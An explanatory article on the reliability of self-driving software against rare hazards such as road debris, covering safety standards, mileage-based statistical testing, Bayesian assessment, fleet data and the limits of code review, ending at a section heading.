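# Can self-driving software be made reliable enough to trust with rare hazards such as road debris?

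## What counts as a bug in self-driving software, and why road debris is a hard case

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates using data from cameras and other sensors. Engineers write part of this large program by hand. The rest consists of neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training process fits to recorded examples. Every car in a fleet runs the same version of the software, so they all share any defect in it.

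A *fault*, commonly called a bug, is a defect in the software, whether or not anything has triggered it yet. A *failure* occurs when something triggers a fault and the car behaves wrongly. Rare hazards are a hard case because a fault can remain in a fleet's software for years without causing a failure if nothing triggers it. Road debris, such as a tyre, a mattress or a ladder, is one of these hazards. Any one car seldom meets it, the pieces vary widely in shape, and a car on a freeway has little time to react.

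### Who is driving

The consequences of a fault depend on whether a person is there to catch the mistake. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE, provides the usual vocabulary. It sorts systems into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The most important boundary is between level 2, where the human still performs part of the driving task, and level 3, where the system performs all of it. According to a chart from SAE (2021), the person in the driver's seat is driving at levels up to 2, even with their feet off the pedals, but is not driving at level 3 or above while the feature is on.

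*Driver assistance* steers and brakes while a human watches the road and stands ready to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance, and it is the only version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla owners can get, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026). An *automated driving system* does the whole driving task without a human driver, within set operating conditions (certain roads, speeds, weather and times). Waymo's robotaxis use such a system and had driven more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Tesla also runs a much smaller driverless taxi service. It keeps mainly to low-speed routes and mostly avoids highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), which also keeps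 it away from most freeway debris.

With driver assistance, a driver who looks up in time can steer around an object the software misses, though in 2025 a supervised Tesla still hit a piece of metal on a freeway. A driverless car lacks this backup. Its operator may employ remote assistants whom the car can call on, but Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks an assistant could need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene (*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*). A car travels almost 600 metres in twenty seconds at 65 miles an hour, so the software has to handle an object in the lane ahead on its own.

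### One metal ramp, from sensor to brake

Suppose a steel loading ramp has fallen off a trailer and lies in the middle lane of a freeway as a car approaches. The ramp is two metres long and fifteen centimetres high at its raised end.

The car first collects data from its *sensors*. Cameras record light and colour. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. Lidar does something similar with laser pulses, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Companies use different combinations of these sensors. *Perception* software then turns the data into a list of objects and free space. If there is debris in the car's lane, the list should include a stationary object there, with its distance and height.

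*Prediction* estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The ramp will stay where it is, but the van in front may brake or swerve because of it. *Planning* then chooses a path and a speed. The car might slow down, change lanes if the next lane is free, or let the ramp pass between its wheels. *Control* converts the chosen path into a steering angle and a brake pressure. Each stage works from the output of the one before, so if perception leaves the ramp off the list, planning will produce a path straight over it and control will follow that path.

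The car can hit the ramp for quite different reasons, though, and an observer at the roadside could not tell them apart.

One is a plain coding fault. Many lidar points come from the road surface itself, and a hand-written filter can remove them before the software searches for objects. The filter estimates the height of the road and keeps only points that are more than, say, five centimetres above it. If the estimate for one patch of road divides zero by zero, standard computer arithmetic returns NaN ("not a number"). Testing whether a point is higher than NaN always gives false, so the filter discards every point in the patch, including the valid ones from the ramp.

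The ramp is made up, but engineers have found this kind of defect in real vehicles. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, list mishandled NaN values among the results of a stress-testing project on autonomous vehicles. They also list arrays too small for their data, programs that failed to reject stale data, and timing errors that wrongly inserted or removed items in lists of perceived objects. Such a timing error could delete the ramp after the perception software had detected it.

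The collision can also happen when the code has no mistakes and the computer does all its arithmetic correctly. In this case, the filter works and passes the data to a neural network that detects objects. The network's training examples showed many cars, trucks, pedestrians and traffic cones, but hardly any loading ramps. A grey ramp lying almost flat on grey concrete looks more like a road repair than like any of the objects it saw often. The network gives the ramp a score of 0.2, but the program requires 0.5 to list an object, so it leaves the ramp off the list.

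Koopman calls such a case an edge case, meaning anything missing from or under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. His team examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Ordinary things in a new combination can cause the same trouble, as when a ramp usually seen on the back of a trailer turns up alone in a lane.

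The car may also hit the ramp when perception works perfectly, because the designers did not fully define which objects it may drive over. Cars run over flattened cardboard and plastic bags all the time, and braking hard for them would be dangerous. The designers might therefore let the car pass over anything lower than its underbody, without considering objects that tip up when a tyre touches one end. Following that rule, the planner would drive over the ramp, which would tip up into the floor of the car. This is a *specification gap*, a situation that the designers did not foresee or define, so the code does what they asked and the car still behaves wrongly. Testing the planner against its written requirements would not reveal the problem.

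Of these, only the NaN mistake is a bug in the ordinary sense. The program does something its author didn't intend, and a colleague who knows the intention would agree on which line is wrong. The missed ramp can't be traced to a line like that. Koopman and Wagner attribute this to the lack of a requirements document for a learned component. The training data serve as the requirements instead, and it is hard to say how anyone would know they are complete. So even if a company could remove every coding fault from its software, its cars could still hit the ramp.

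### How the safety standards divide the matter

The car industry has separate standards for the two sorts of problem. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers random hardware failures, such as a broken chip, and systematic ones, such as the NaN mistake. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that remain when all of those faults are absent. Its examples include a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly and an algorithm that copes badly with variations in sensor input. According to the standard, these problems matter particularly in systems that use machine learning.

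The central term in ISO 21448 is *functional insufficiency*, which covers both of the ramp collisions that involve no coding fault. The missing rule about what the car may drive over is an insufficiency of specification, and the detector's low score is a performance insufficiency. The standard calls the circumstances that set off the hazard *triggering conditions*, which here would be a low grey object on a grey road.

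The boundary is partly a convention, and ISO more or less admits that these insufficiencies could also be considered systematic faults. ISO says it treats them separately because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers deviations from it. A manufacturer could therefore comply fully with ISO 26262 without ever asking whether its cars should drive over low objects.

ISO 21448 applies to automation levels 1 to 5, which cover both driver assistance and driverless cars. According to ISO's abstract, it excludes cybersecurity but includes remote operation where that can lead to a hazard. One clause covers known scenarios, and another covers the residual risk from unknown ones. Developers who follow the standard have to argue that the residual risk is acceptable, which is a weaker requirement than showing that no surprises remain. A newer ISO document, *Road vehicles — Safety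 and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with components that use AI.

### What an engineer can still inspect

For most of the field's history, companies built the stages as separate modules with hand-written interfaces between them. After a collision with the ramp, an engineer could replay the recording, read the object list and see at which stage the ramp disappeared. An end-to-end network turns sensor data into driving commands and doesn't have to produce a readable object list along the way.

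Tesla moved away from the modular approach a few years ago. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the modular approach "was so much easier to debug" but that codifying human values proved really difficult. His second remark is about specification gaps. If nobody can write down every rule about what a car may drive over and when, a company can instead train a network on examples of driving. Gaps may remain, and they are harder to see because there is no list of rules to check for missing ones.

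Waymo has kept more of the intermediate output. It also trains its model end to end, and the model's parts also pass each other learned embeddings (strings of numbers with no fixed human meaning). But Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) says that the model produces structured objects, attributes and road elements too. Waymo (2026) argues that pure end-to-end designs risk "black box" failures, and describes a separate onboard layer that monitors every path the driving software proposes. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with firms that have chosen such designs, but Elluswamy concedes much of it in his remark about debugging.

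Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) says that Tesla's newest self-driving software displays a photorealistic overhead view of the scene, generated by the same model that steers. This view could help an engineer, but even if it shows a ramp correctly, the steering may not have taken the ramp into account.

Koopman and Wagner recommended in 2016 that developers let the learned software drive and place all the safety requirements on a monitor, written in conventional code, that shuts the system down when it detects something unsafe. Waymo's layer, by contrast, is AI-based. Conventional code is easier to read and check, but a monitor must detect a ramp to stop the car from hitting it, and hand-written rules have struggled with odd objects.

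The NaN mistake remains possible in any of these designs, because somebody still has to write the code that reads the sensors, synchronises the clocks and manages the memory around the network. A programmer who finds the faulty comparison can correct it and see why the correction works. By contrast, the usual remedy for the missed ramp is more training data that includes ramps, and Koopman warns that such retraining sometimes fails to change the behaviour. He suspects that end-to-end learning is the reason, but calls this speculation.

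### How much harm debris does, and the cost of a false alarm

National crash databases in the United States do not record debris in enough detail to count its victims. *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), by the AAA Foundation, a traffic-safety charity, therefore used police reports from Michigan, the only state its researchers knew of that publishes complete reports, including narratives and diagrams. The researchers found 24,375 reports of crashes from 2018 to 2023 that might have involved debris. They read 901 of them, including nearly all the fatal and serious ones and a small sample of the mild ones, and worked out what share involved debris for each type and severity of crash. They then applied those shares to national counts of similar crashes.

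The estimate was 319,724 police-reported crashes over the six years, with 32,802 injuries and 433 deaths, or about 53,000 crashes and 72 deaths a year. The figures in the last column below are calculated by division from the foundation's totals.

| Type of crash, 2018–2023 | Crashes | Injuries | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a falling object | 139,701 | 13,419 | 101 | 0.7 |
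| Collision with an object lying in the road | 145,436 | 11,114 | 122 | 0.8 |
| Crash after avoiding an object | 34,586 | 8,269 | 210 | 6.1 |

A learned detector has trouble with road debris because many of the objects are rare. Vehicle parts were the largest group, and tyres alone appeared in 68 of the 426 Michigan reports that described debris crashes. A developer can collect pictures of tyres, but the reports also mention a chicken coop, a cattle trough, a kitchen table and a child's playhouse. Koopman calls this pattern a heavy tail, meaning that each item is so rare that the training data probably lack it, but together the items are too numerous to ignore. In about a fifth of the crashes, the police could not identify the object, so a developer would not know what to train the detector on.

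Crashes after an attempt to avoid debris were about a tenth of the total but accounted for nearly half of the deaths. The death estimate is imprecise because it rests on 60 Michigan reports of fatal or serious avoidance crashes, only seven of them fatal, and its 95% interval runs from 21 to 49 deaths a year. Even at 21, the death rate per crash would be more than four times that for hitting an object lying in the road. The table also doesn't compare the risks of swerving and hitting for a driver who sees a ramp in the road ahead, because swerves that ended well and many light impacts never led to a police report. The AAA Foundation cautiously concludes that in some situations hitting the debris may be less hazardous than a sudden evasive manoeuvre.

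These figures all come from traffic in which people did nearly all the driving, and software that checks the next lane before it moves might swerve more safely. But its designers still face a trade-off. If they lowered the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, it would flag the ramp, which scored 0.2, but also shadows, tar patches and plastic bags. The car might then brake hard in front of a truck or swerve towards another lane to avoid something it could have driven over.

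## How much driving would show that failures are rare enough

The most direct way to find out how often a car will hit a ramp or brake for a shadow is to drive it on real roads and count the failures. Engineers can't work out these rates from a detection threshold. But when failures are rare, a test may end without any, which could mean either that the car is safe or that the test was too short. Engineers can calculate how long the test has to be.

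### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance, r, of crashing in each mile it drives, independently of the other miles. Its chance of driving one mile without crashing is 1 − r, so its chance of driving n miles without crashing is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small.

Now suppose the car has driven n miles without a crash. By convention, statisticians reject any crash rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate r satisfies e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 2.996, or roughly 3. This is the *rule of three*: if no event occurs in n miles, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n per mile. After a million miles without a crash, for example, the limit is three crashes per million miles.

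By the same rule, showing with 95% confidence that crashes happen less than once per million miles takes three million miles without a crash. Showing it with 99% confidence takes 4.6 million.

A safe car can easily fail this test. A car whose true crash rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of finishing without a crash. A car four times safer has a little under a 50% chance, and one about 13 times safer has an 80% chance. A car that crashes once can still pass, but the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.7, which increases the total distance it must drive by more than half.

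### Deaths per mile

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Its benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by this rate is 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

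The required distances are longer once deaths occur. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, a company would have to record 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. If the cars really were 20% safer than people, a company trying to prove it would have an even chance of succeeding after 5 billion miles and an 80% chance after 11 billion. If they were only 5% safer, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles.

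More common events take much less driving to test for. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, to show that their rate is no higher.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that the models that give estimates in the billions of miles use a normal (bell-curve) distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Using a more exact method for zero to ten fatal crashes, he found that the required mileage was "only in the millions" for fleets in California, the United States and China, but 1.9 billion miles in Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare. He and Kalra and Paddock disagree less than it seems, because they also have an estimate in the millions, 275 million miles, which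 they calculated without the normal distribution. Their estimates in the billions are for the harder task of proving a modest improvement when some deaths are bound to occur.

The benchmark also changes over time. The US rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.34 for 2022. With the 2022 rate as the benchmark, 224 million miles without a death would be enough.

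### How driving compares with flying

Aircraft engineers faced this problem much earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system whose probability of failing during a 10-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for a failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

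Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, the *reliability growth model*. Developers normally fix a program each time it fails, so its record improves. The model fits a curve to that record and extrapolates it. They used data from an earlier experiment on a program called A1, which failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the failure probability by about three-quarters, so 23 fixes would meet the aircraft target.

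But a bug has to cause a failure before anyone can find it this way. The 23rd bug would show up on about one input in 10¹⁴. At ten inputs a second, finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli repeated the calculation for a slow system that receives one input a minute, tested at 1,000 times its normal speed, with a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Finding the last bug would still take between 19 and 66 years.

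Matching human drivers is a far less demanding target than the aircraft one. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in about 3.7 million hours, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The aircraft target works out at 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is about 2,700 times stricter. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and rates from there up to 10⁻³ "moderate reliability", so matching human drivers counts as moderate, though near the strict end. RAND's 275 million miles amount to 11 million hours, which a large fleet can drive. A company that wanted to show its cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would have to demonstrate ultrareliability.

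Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also published an analysis in 1993 of how much confidence a failure-free test can justify. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) restates one of its results, that a system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. If every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, the chance of lasting another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when the two periods are equal. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of lasting another 100,000 is only about 1%.

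The test must also resemble real use. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. Testing reached that scale, but according to Littlewood the tests did not represent the demands the plant would produce. The experts settled for a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands.

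Testing can support much stronger claims about small pieces of a program. Ashmore says in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that 4.61 million successful tests support a failure probability of at most one in a million, with 99% confidence. His test set-up ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine could finish in under eight minutes. An engineer might use this method to test the filter that removes road-surface points from lidar data, provided the inputs resembled real roads. Engineers measure the reliability of real-time software per hour, so for that software the same calculation gives 4.61 million hours of testing.

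### The miles needed for debris

The AAA Foundation's estimates allow the same calculation for debris. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, a figure that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes to federal agencies. Dividing that mileage by the foundation's annual averages gives the middle column below, and the rule of three gives the last column.

| Event involving debris | Human drivers have one about every | Event-free miles for 95% confidence of matching them |
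|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 60 million miles | 180 million |
| Injury | 585 million miles | 1.8 billion |
| Death | 44 billion miles | 130 billion |

A company could hope to drive 180 million miles, but the figure for deaths is one per 44 billion miles. At 60 miles an hour, that is one death in about 740 million hours, close to the one failure per billion hours that Littlewood quotes for flight-control software.

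The distances in the table are rough. Kalra and Paddock put total driving in 2013 at nearly 3 trillion miles, and using that figure would shorten every distance by about 6%. One crash can injure or kill several people, so crashes with injuries are rarer than injuries, and a careful test would need more miles than the table shows.

The type of road matters more. A company could drive its 180 million miles on slow city streets, where a car has time to stop for a mattress, and learn little about freeways. A fair test would compare freeway miles with debris crashes on freeways, but the national averages are based on 3.2 trillion miles on every kind of road.

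The figures for human drivers also leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police. Kalra and Paddock put the reported crash rate at 190 per 100 million miles, but say the true rate could be 382. If debris crashes are underreported to the same extent, human drivers have one about every 30 million miles, and a fleet would need only 90 million miles without one to show that it does as well. Self-driving cars may record every minor impact, so a company that compared all of these with police reports would make its fleet look worse than it is.

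Counting miles is an indirect measure, because most miles contain no debris. An assessor could count decisions instead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) does this for an onboard monitor that either allows the planned path or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening for a harmless bag or by allowing the car to drive at a ramp lying in the road. Some logs record that a failure occurred but not which kind. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious.

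Better logs take a lot of work to produce. When the monitor brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to work out whether the car would have hit anything if it hadn't braked, usually by simulating the drive without the braking. Salako and Muhammad's model doesn't account for errors in those judgements.

### Every update changes the car

These calculations all assume that the car stays the same as it accumulates miles, but developers keep changing the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim about a version of the software only if they use that version, so each version needs some road testing of its own.

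Most updates presumably improve the car, but one bad update can outweigh many good ones. Littlewood points out that there is no upper limit to the damage a faulty fix can do, and that the record from before the fix contains no information about that damage. To be cautious, he would treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last fix. For a car with 170 million failure-free miles, the count would restart at zero after an update.

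Keeping a failure on record can be stricter than starting again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a result by Littlewood and his colleague David Wright, who showed that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. Suppose a fleet has its first debris crash after 60 million miles. If the company resets the count, it needs another 180 million clean miles. If it keeps the crash on record, the multiplier of 4.7 applies and it needs about 225 million more. If the crash comes later than about 105 million miles, the reset is stricter by this simple calculation.

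A company might prefer to rely on the trend across versions. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, tried this with 51 months of Waymo's test data. They counted 528 disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the software. They fitted eight growth models, checked each one's past predictions and corrected the models whose predictions had been too optimistic or too pessimistic. Their best estimate at the end was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

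They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for judging safety. The latest update might have made the car much worse, and the model would keep predicting improvement until the next failure. Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger. Safety drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to, and sometimes neither they nor the car notices a hazard that happens to do no harm. As the software improves, drivers may also pay less attention, which would reduce disengagements further without making the car safer.

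### Why rare hazards slow improvement

Fixing faults as they appear makes software more reliable, but the gains shrink because frequent faults tend to show up early. The faults that remain are harder to find, and fixing each one helps less. Littlewood gives the example of a command-and-control program. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, its estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds, so the estimate had risen less than fourfold while total running time had risen nearly twelvefold.

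Software can contain many of these obscure faults. Littlewood reproduces data that Edward Adams published in 1984 on nine large IBM products. In each, about a third of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. In a fleet of 5,000 machines, such a fault would cause a failure about once a year. Running a large fleet therefore reveals rare faults sooner, but every machine has the fault in the meantime.

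The variety of road debris has a similar effect. Imagine two fleets that each hit something once per 100,000 miles. In one, a single coding fault causes every collision, so fixing it prevents them all. The other has trouble with 1,000 kinds of unfamiliar object and hits each kind once per 100 million miles. After a million miles, it has had about ten collisions, probably with ten different kinds. If its developers retrain the software to recognise all ten, the collision rate falls by only 1%. Even after 100 million miles, the fleet would have hit only about 63% of the kinds. This example assumes that retraining always works, but Koopman warns that it sometimes fails.

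The two fleets have the same crash rate at the start, so the developers could not use a mileage test to tell which one they had. They would have to look at what the cars had hit.

### Starting from other evidence

So far, this section has considered only mileage as evidence. In a mailing-list exchange quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini says it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the claims a developer could already make. He argues that any developer would take precautions that give some confidence in a car before it goes on the road.

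*Bayesian* methods start from such a belief, called the prior, and revise it as results come in. A complete prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Engineers rarely have evidence that detailed, so they often choose a prior because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy. With few or no failures in the data, that choice can largely determine the answer.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to get around this problem. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets an engineering goal. Among all the priors that fit this belief, the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. When there have been no failures, this prior allows only two possibilities, that the car just meets the goal or that its failure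 rate is just above the limit the assessor wants to rule out.

In the main example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as people. Prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the cars meet the goal. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to slightly more than double the odds. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, because a car that misses the goal would have been more likely to kill someone in that mile. After 69 million such miles, the odds are high enough. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence starts at 1 to 9 and has to multiply the odds by 171. This takes 476 million miles without a death, more than the 275 million from the rule of three.

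The same belief about debris crashes would cut the required driving from the 180 million miles in the table to about 45 million, and for deaths from debris, from 130 billion miles to about 33 billion. A strong prior reduces the miles needed by a factor of about four, which helps with crashes but makes little practical difference for deaths.

The 90% is hard to justify because the assessor must be nearly convinced, before any road testing, that the cars are 100 times safer than people. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

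Littlewood shows how much such a backup could contribute in a nuclear plant. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a flaw, the two together fail at most once in a million demands. This calculation holds only if a flaw in the backup is statistically independent of failures of the main system. The calculation is harder to apply to a ramp in the road, because the backup would have to detect the ramp, and software that recognises odd objects is rarely simple. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that finding support for sufficiently strong prior beliefs still requires investigation.

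The conservative method also requires a great deal of driving once people have died. In one example, the cars have killed 43 people. Classical statistics requires about 5 billion miles to support a claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to updates. If the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. If the assessor is only 99% sure, the new version needs 19 million clean miles. At 80% it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor's prior confidence applied to the old version, and the assessor knows only that the new one is probably at least as good. A developer who can show that an update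 did not make the software less reliable can therefore avoid a great deal of driving, but a vague expectation of improvement does little to reduce the miles needed.

### Whether large fleets settle the matter

RAND's 400-year figure assumes a hundred cars, and Jones calls it "just silly" because companies now have far more. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day at 25 miles an hour for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

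Such a fleet would drive 625 million miles a year. It would need three and a half months to cover the distance for debris crashes, just under three years for debris injuries, and more than 200 years for debris deaths. Jones is therefore right that RAND's small fleet makes some of the waiting times look absurd. Strigini defends RAND by arguing that its conclusion holds if mileage without an accident is the only evidence of safety, and he grants that the argument assumes neither the car nor its use changes.

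That assumption is the main difficulty for real fleets. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, which exceeds the 180 million needed for a claim about debris crashes, but several versions of the software drove those miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found three versions in Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, and estimated that the cars drove about 116 million miles in four cities in that period. An even split would give each version about 39 million miles. That is enough for a claim about crashes or injuries in general, but not for one about debris crashes, unless the assessor can justify carrying over evidence from earlier versions.

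Jones also points to Tesla, which has sold over a million cars a year, though he says he doesn't know how many miles they drive autonomously. Those cars could collect billions of miles on all sorts of roads. But their owners supervise the software, and if a driver steers around a ladder that the software would have hit, no collision is recorded. The mileage therefore shows how safe the software and the driver are together. To learn what the car would have done alone, Tesla would have to reconstruct each takeover, much as Salako and Muhammad's assessors do for the monitor.

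Simulation is another way to collect miles quickly. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and over 10 billion in simulation. Zhao and colleagues accept simulated driving as evidence only to the extent that the simulator is trustworthy. For debris, the simulator must reproduce the odd objects that the designers did not think of, and it is most likely to lack those objects.

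A fleet that did all of the country's driving would cover 130 billion miles in about two weeks. But by then everyone on the road would already depend on the software, and Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that cars are safe before the public uses them. Salako and Muhammad describe a compromise that Peter Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. A company starts with limited use, and its clean record supports a claim about safety only for a limited period ahead. As safe miles add up, the company can justify putting more cars on the road.

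## What code review and studies of known bugs have found

An engineer who reads the code can find a fault that no car has triggered yet. Code review might also provide some of the prior confidence that Zhao and colleagues' method requires before it can reduce the number of test miles, depending on which faults reviewers find and which they miss.

### How engineers inspect code

The oldest method is *peer review*. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a colleague reads it before it goes into the main version of the program. The colleague can ask what the programmer meant the code to do and check whether it does. But reviewers get tired, and they often see little of the program beyond the changed lines.

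*Coding rules* limit how programmers use a language, so that dangerous mistakes are harder to make or easier to see. C and C++ allow a program to write past the end of an array or use a variable before it has a value, often without warning. MISRA C, a rule set that began in the British car industry, forbids both. Driving software mostly needs the related rules for C++, which makes up about 92% of Autoware and 75% of Apollo, two large open-source driving systems (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*).

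*Static analysis* tools examine a program without running it. They can enforce some coding rules from the text alone, for example by searching for a banned command. For other rules, according to *The MISRA C Coding Standard* (2018), a tool has to work out which lines can run after which, what a pointer may point to, or what values a variable may take. For instance, to enforce the ban on using variables that have no value, it has to follow every route through the code that could reach the variable.

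CodeQL, the tool that Cheng and colleagues used, turns source code into a database that records the structure of the statements, the order in which they can run and the flow of data between them. An engineer then writes queries for the database, for example to find every number that arrives in a message and is used as a position in an array without being checked. CodeQL can follow such a number through several files, which a human reviewer would find tedious.

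Companies usually combine these methods. *Engineering Autonomous Driving Software* (2014) describes an automated routine that runs the tests under a memory checker, records which statements the tests executed, and then checks whether the code follows the coding guidelines. Many of those guidelines cover matters of readability such as indentation, comments and variable names.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard, requires this work to be more rigorous when the danger is greater. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that engineers rate each hazard from A to D, with D for the highest risk, and that the software requirements derived from a hazard take the same rating. The standard also requires evidence about the software itself. Salako and Muhammad list written safety requirements, verification of each unit, tests of the assembled program, and a justification for the tools and any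 reused code.

### A filter that passes review

Suppose a company's cars keep braking for manhole covers. A programmer adds a filter to the perception software that discards anything low and stationary as road clutter:

```
CLUTTER_HEIGHT = 0.20    # metres
STILL_SPEED    = 0.5     # metres per second

for each cluster of sensor returns on the road:
    if cluster.height < CLUTTER_HEIGHT
       and cluster.speed < STILL_SPEED:
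        discard cluster          # manhole covers, road joints
    else:
        add cluster to object list
```

A colleague reviews the change. The constants have units that match the rest of the program, the comparisons point the right way, and the comment explains what the filter is for. The programmer has written tests showing that the filter removes a manhole cover from the list but keeps a stopped car and a standing child. All the tests pass, so the colleague approves the change, and the cars no longer brake for manhole covers.

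The steel ramp from the first section is fifteen centimetres high and lies still, so the filter deletes it. The filter would also delete a ladder lying flat or a strip of tread from a truck tyre. A static analysis tool would not flag this code, because every variable has a value and both branches can run.

Inspection would be much better at catching other mistakes in the same few lines. If the programmer had typed 20 instead of 0.20, thinking in centimetres, the filter would discard every stationary object less than 20 metres high, including stopped trucks. A reviewer might notice, the test with the stopped car would fail, and the compiler could reject the line if the program gave metres and centimetres different types. If the loop ran one step past the end of the list of clusters, a static analysis tool would have a good chance of catching it.

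A rule that programs must check the values they receive from sensors would also expose the missing check for NaN (not a number). If a cluster's height were NaN, the test against 0.20 would give false, so the cluster would stay on the object list. That is the safer outcome here, but only because the programmer happened to write the comparison in that direction.

A reviewer can't tell from the file alone that 0.20 is the wrong number, because the right one depends on the car's ground clearance, the noise in its sensors and the things that fall off trucks. The reviewer could find the problem by asking what else is lower than 20 centimetres and doesn't move, or by running the filter on recordings that contain debris. But lowering the threshold to 0.10 might bring back some of the braking for manhole covers. If the designers never decided which low objects the car must avoid, the filter has a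 specification gap, and the reviewer has no requirement to check the code against.

Code review reveals even less about a learned detector. Reviewers can read the code that loads and runs the network, but whatever the network has learned about ramps is spread over a huge number of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them that a weight of 0.0317 should have been 0.0298.

### Bugs in public driving code

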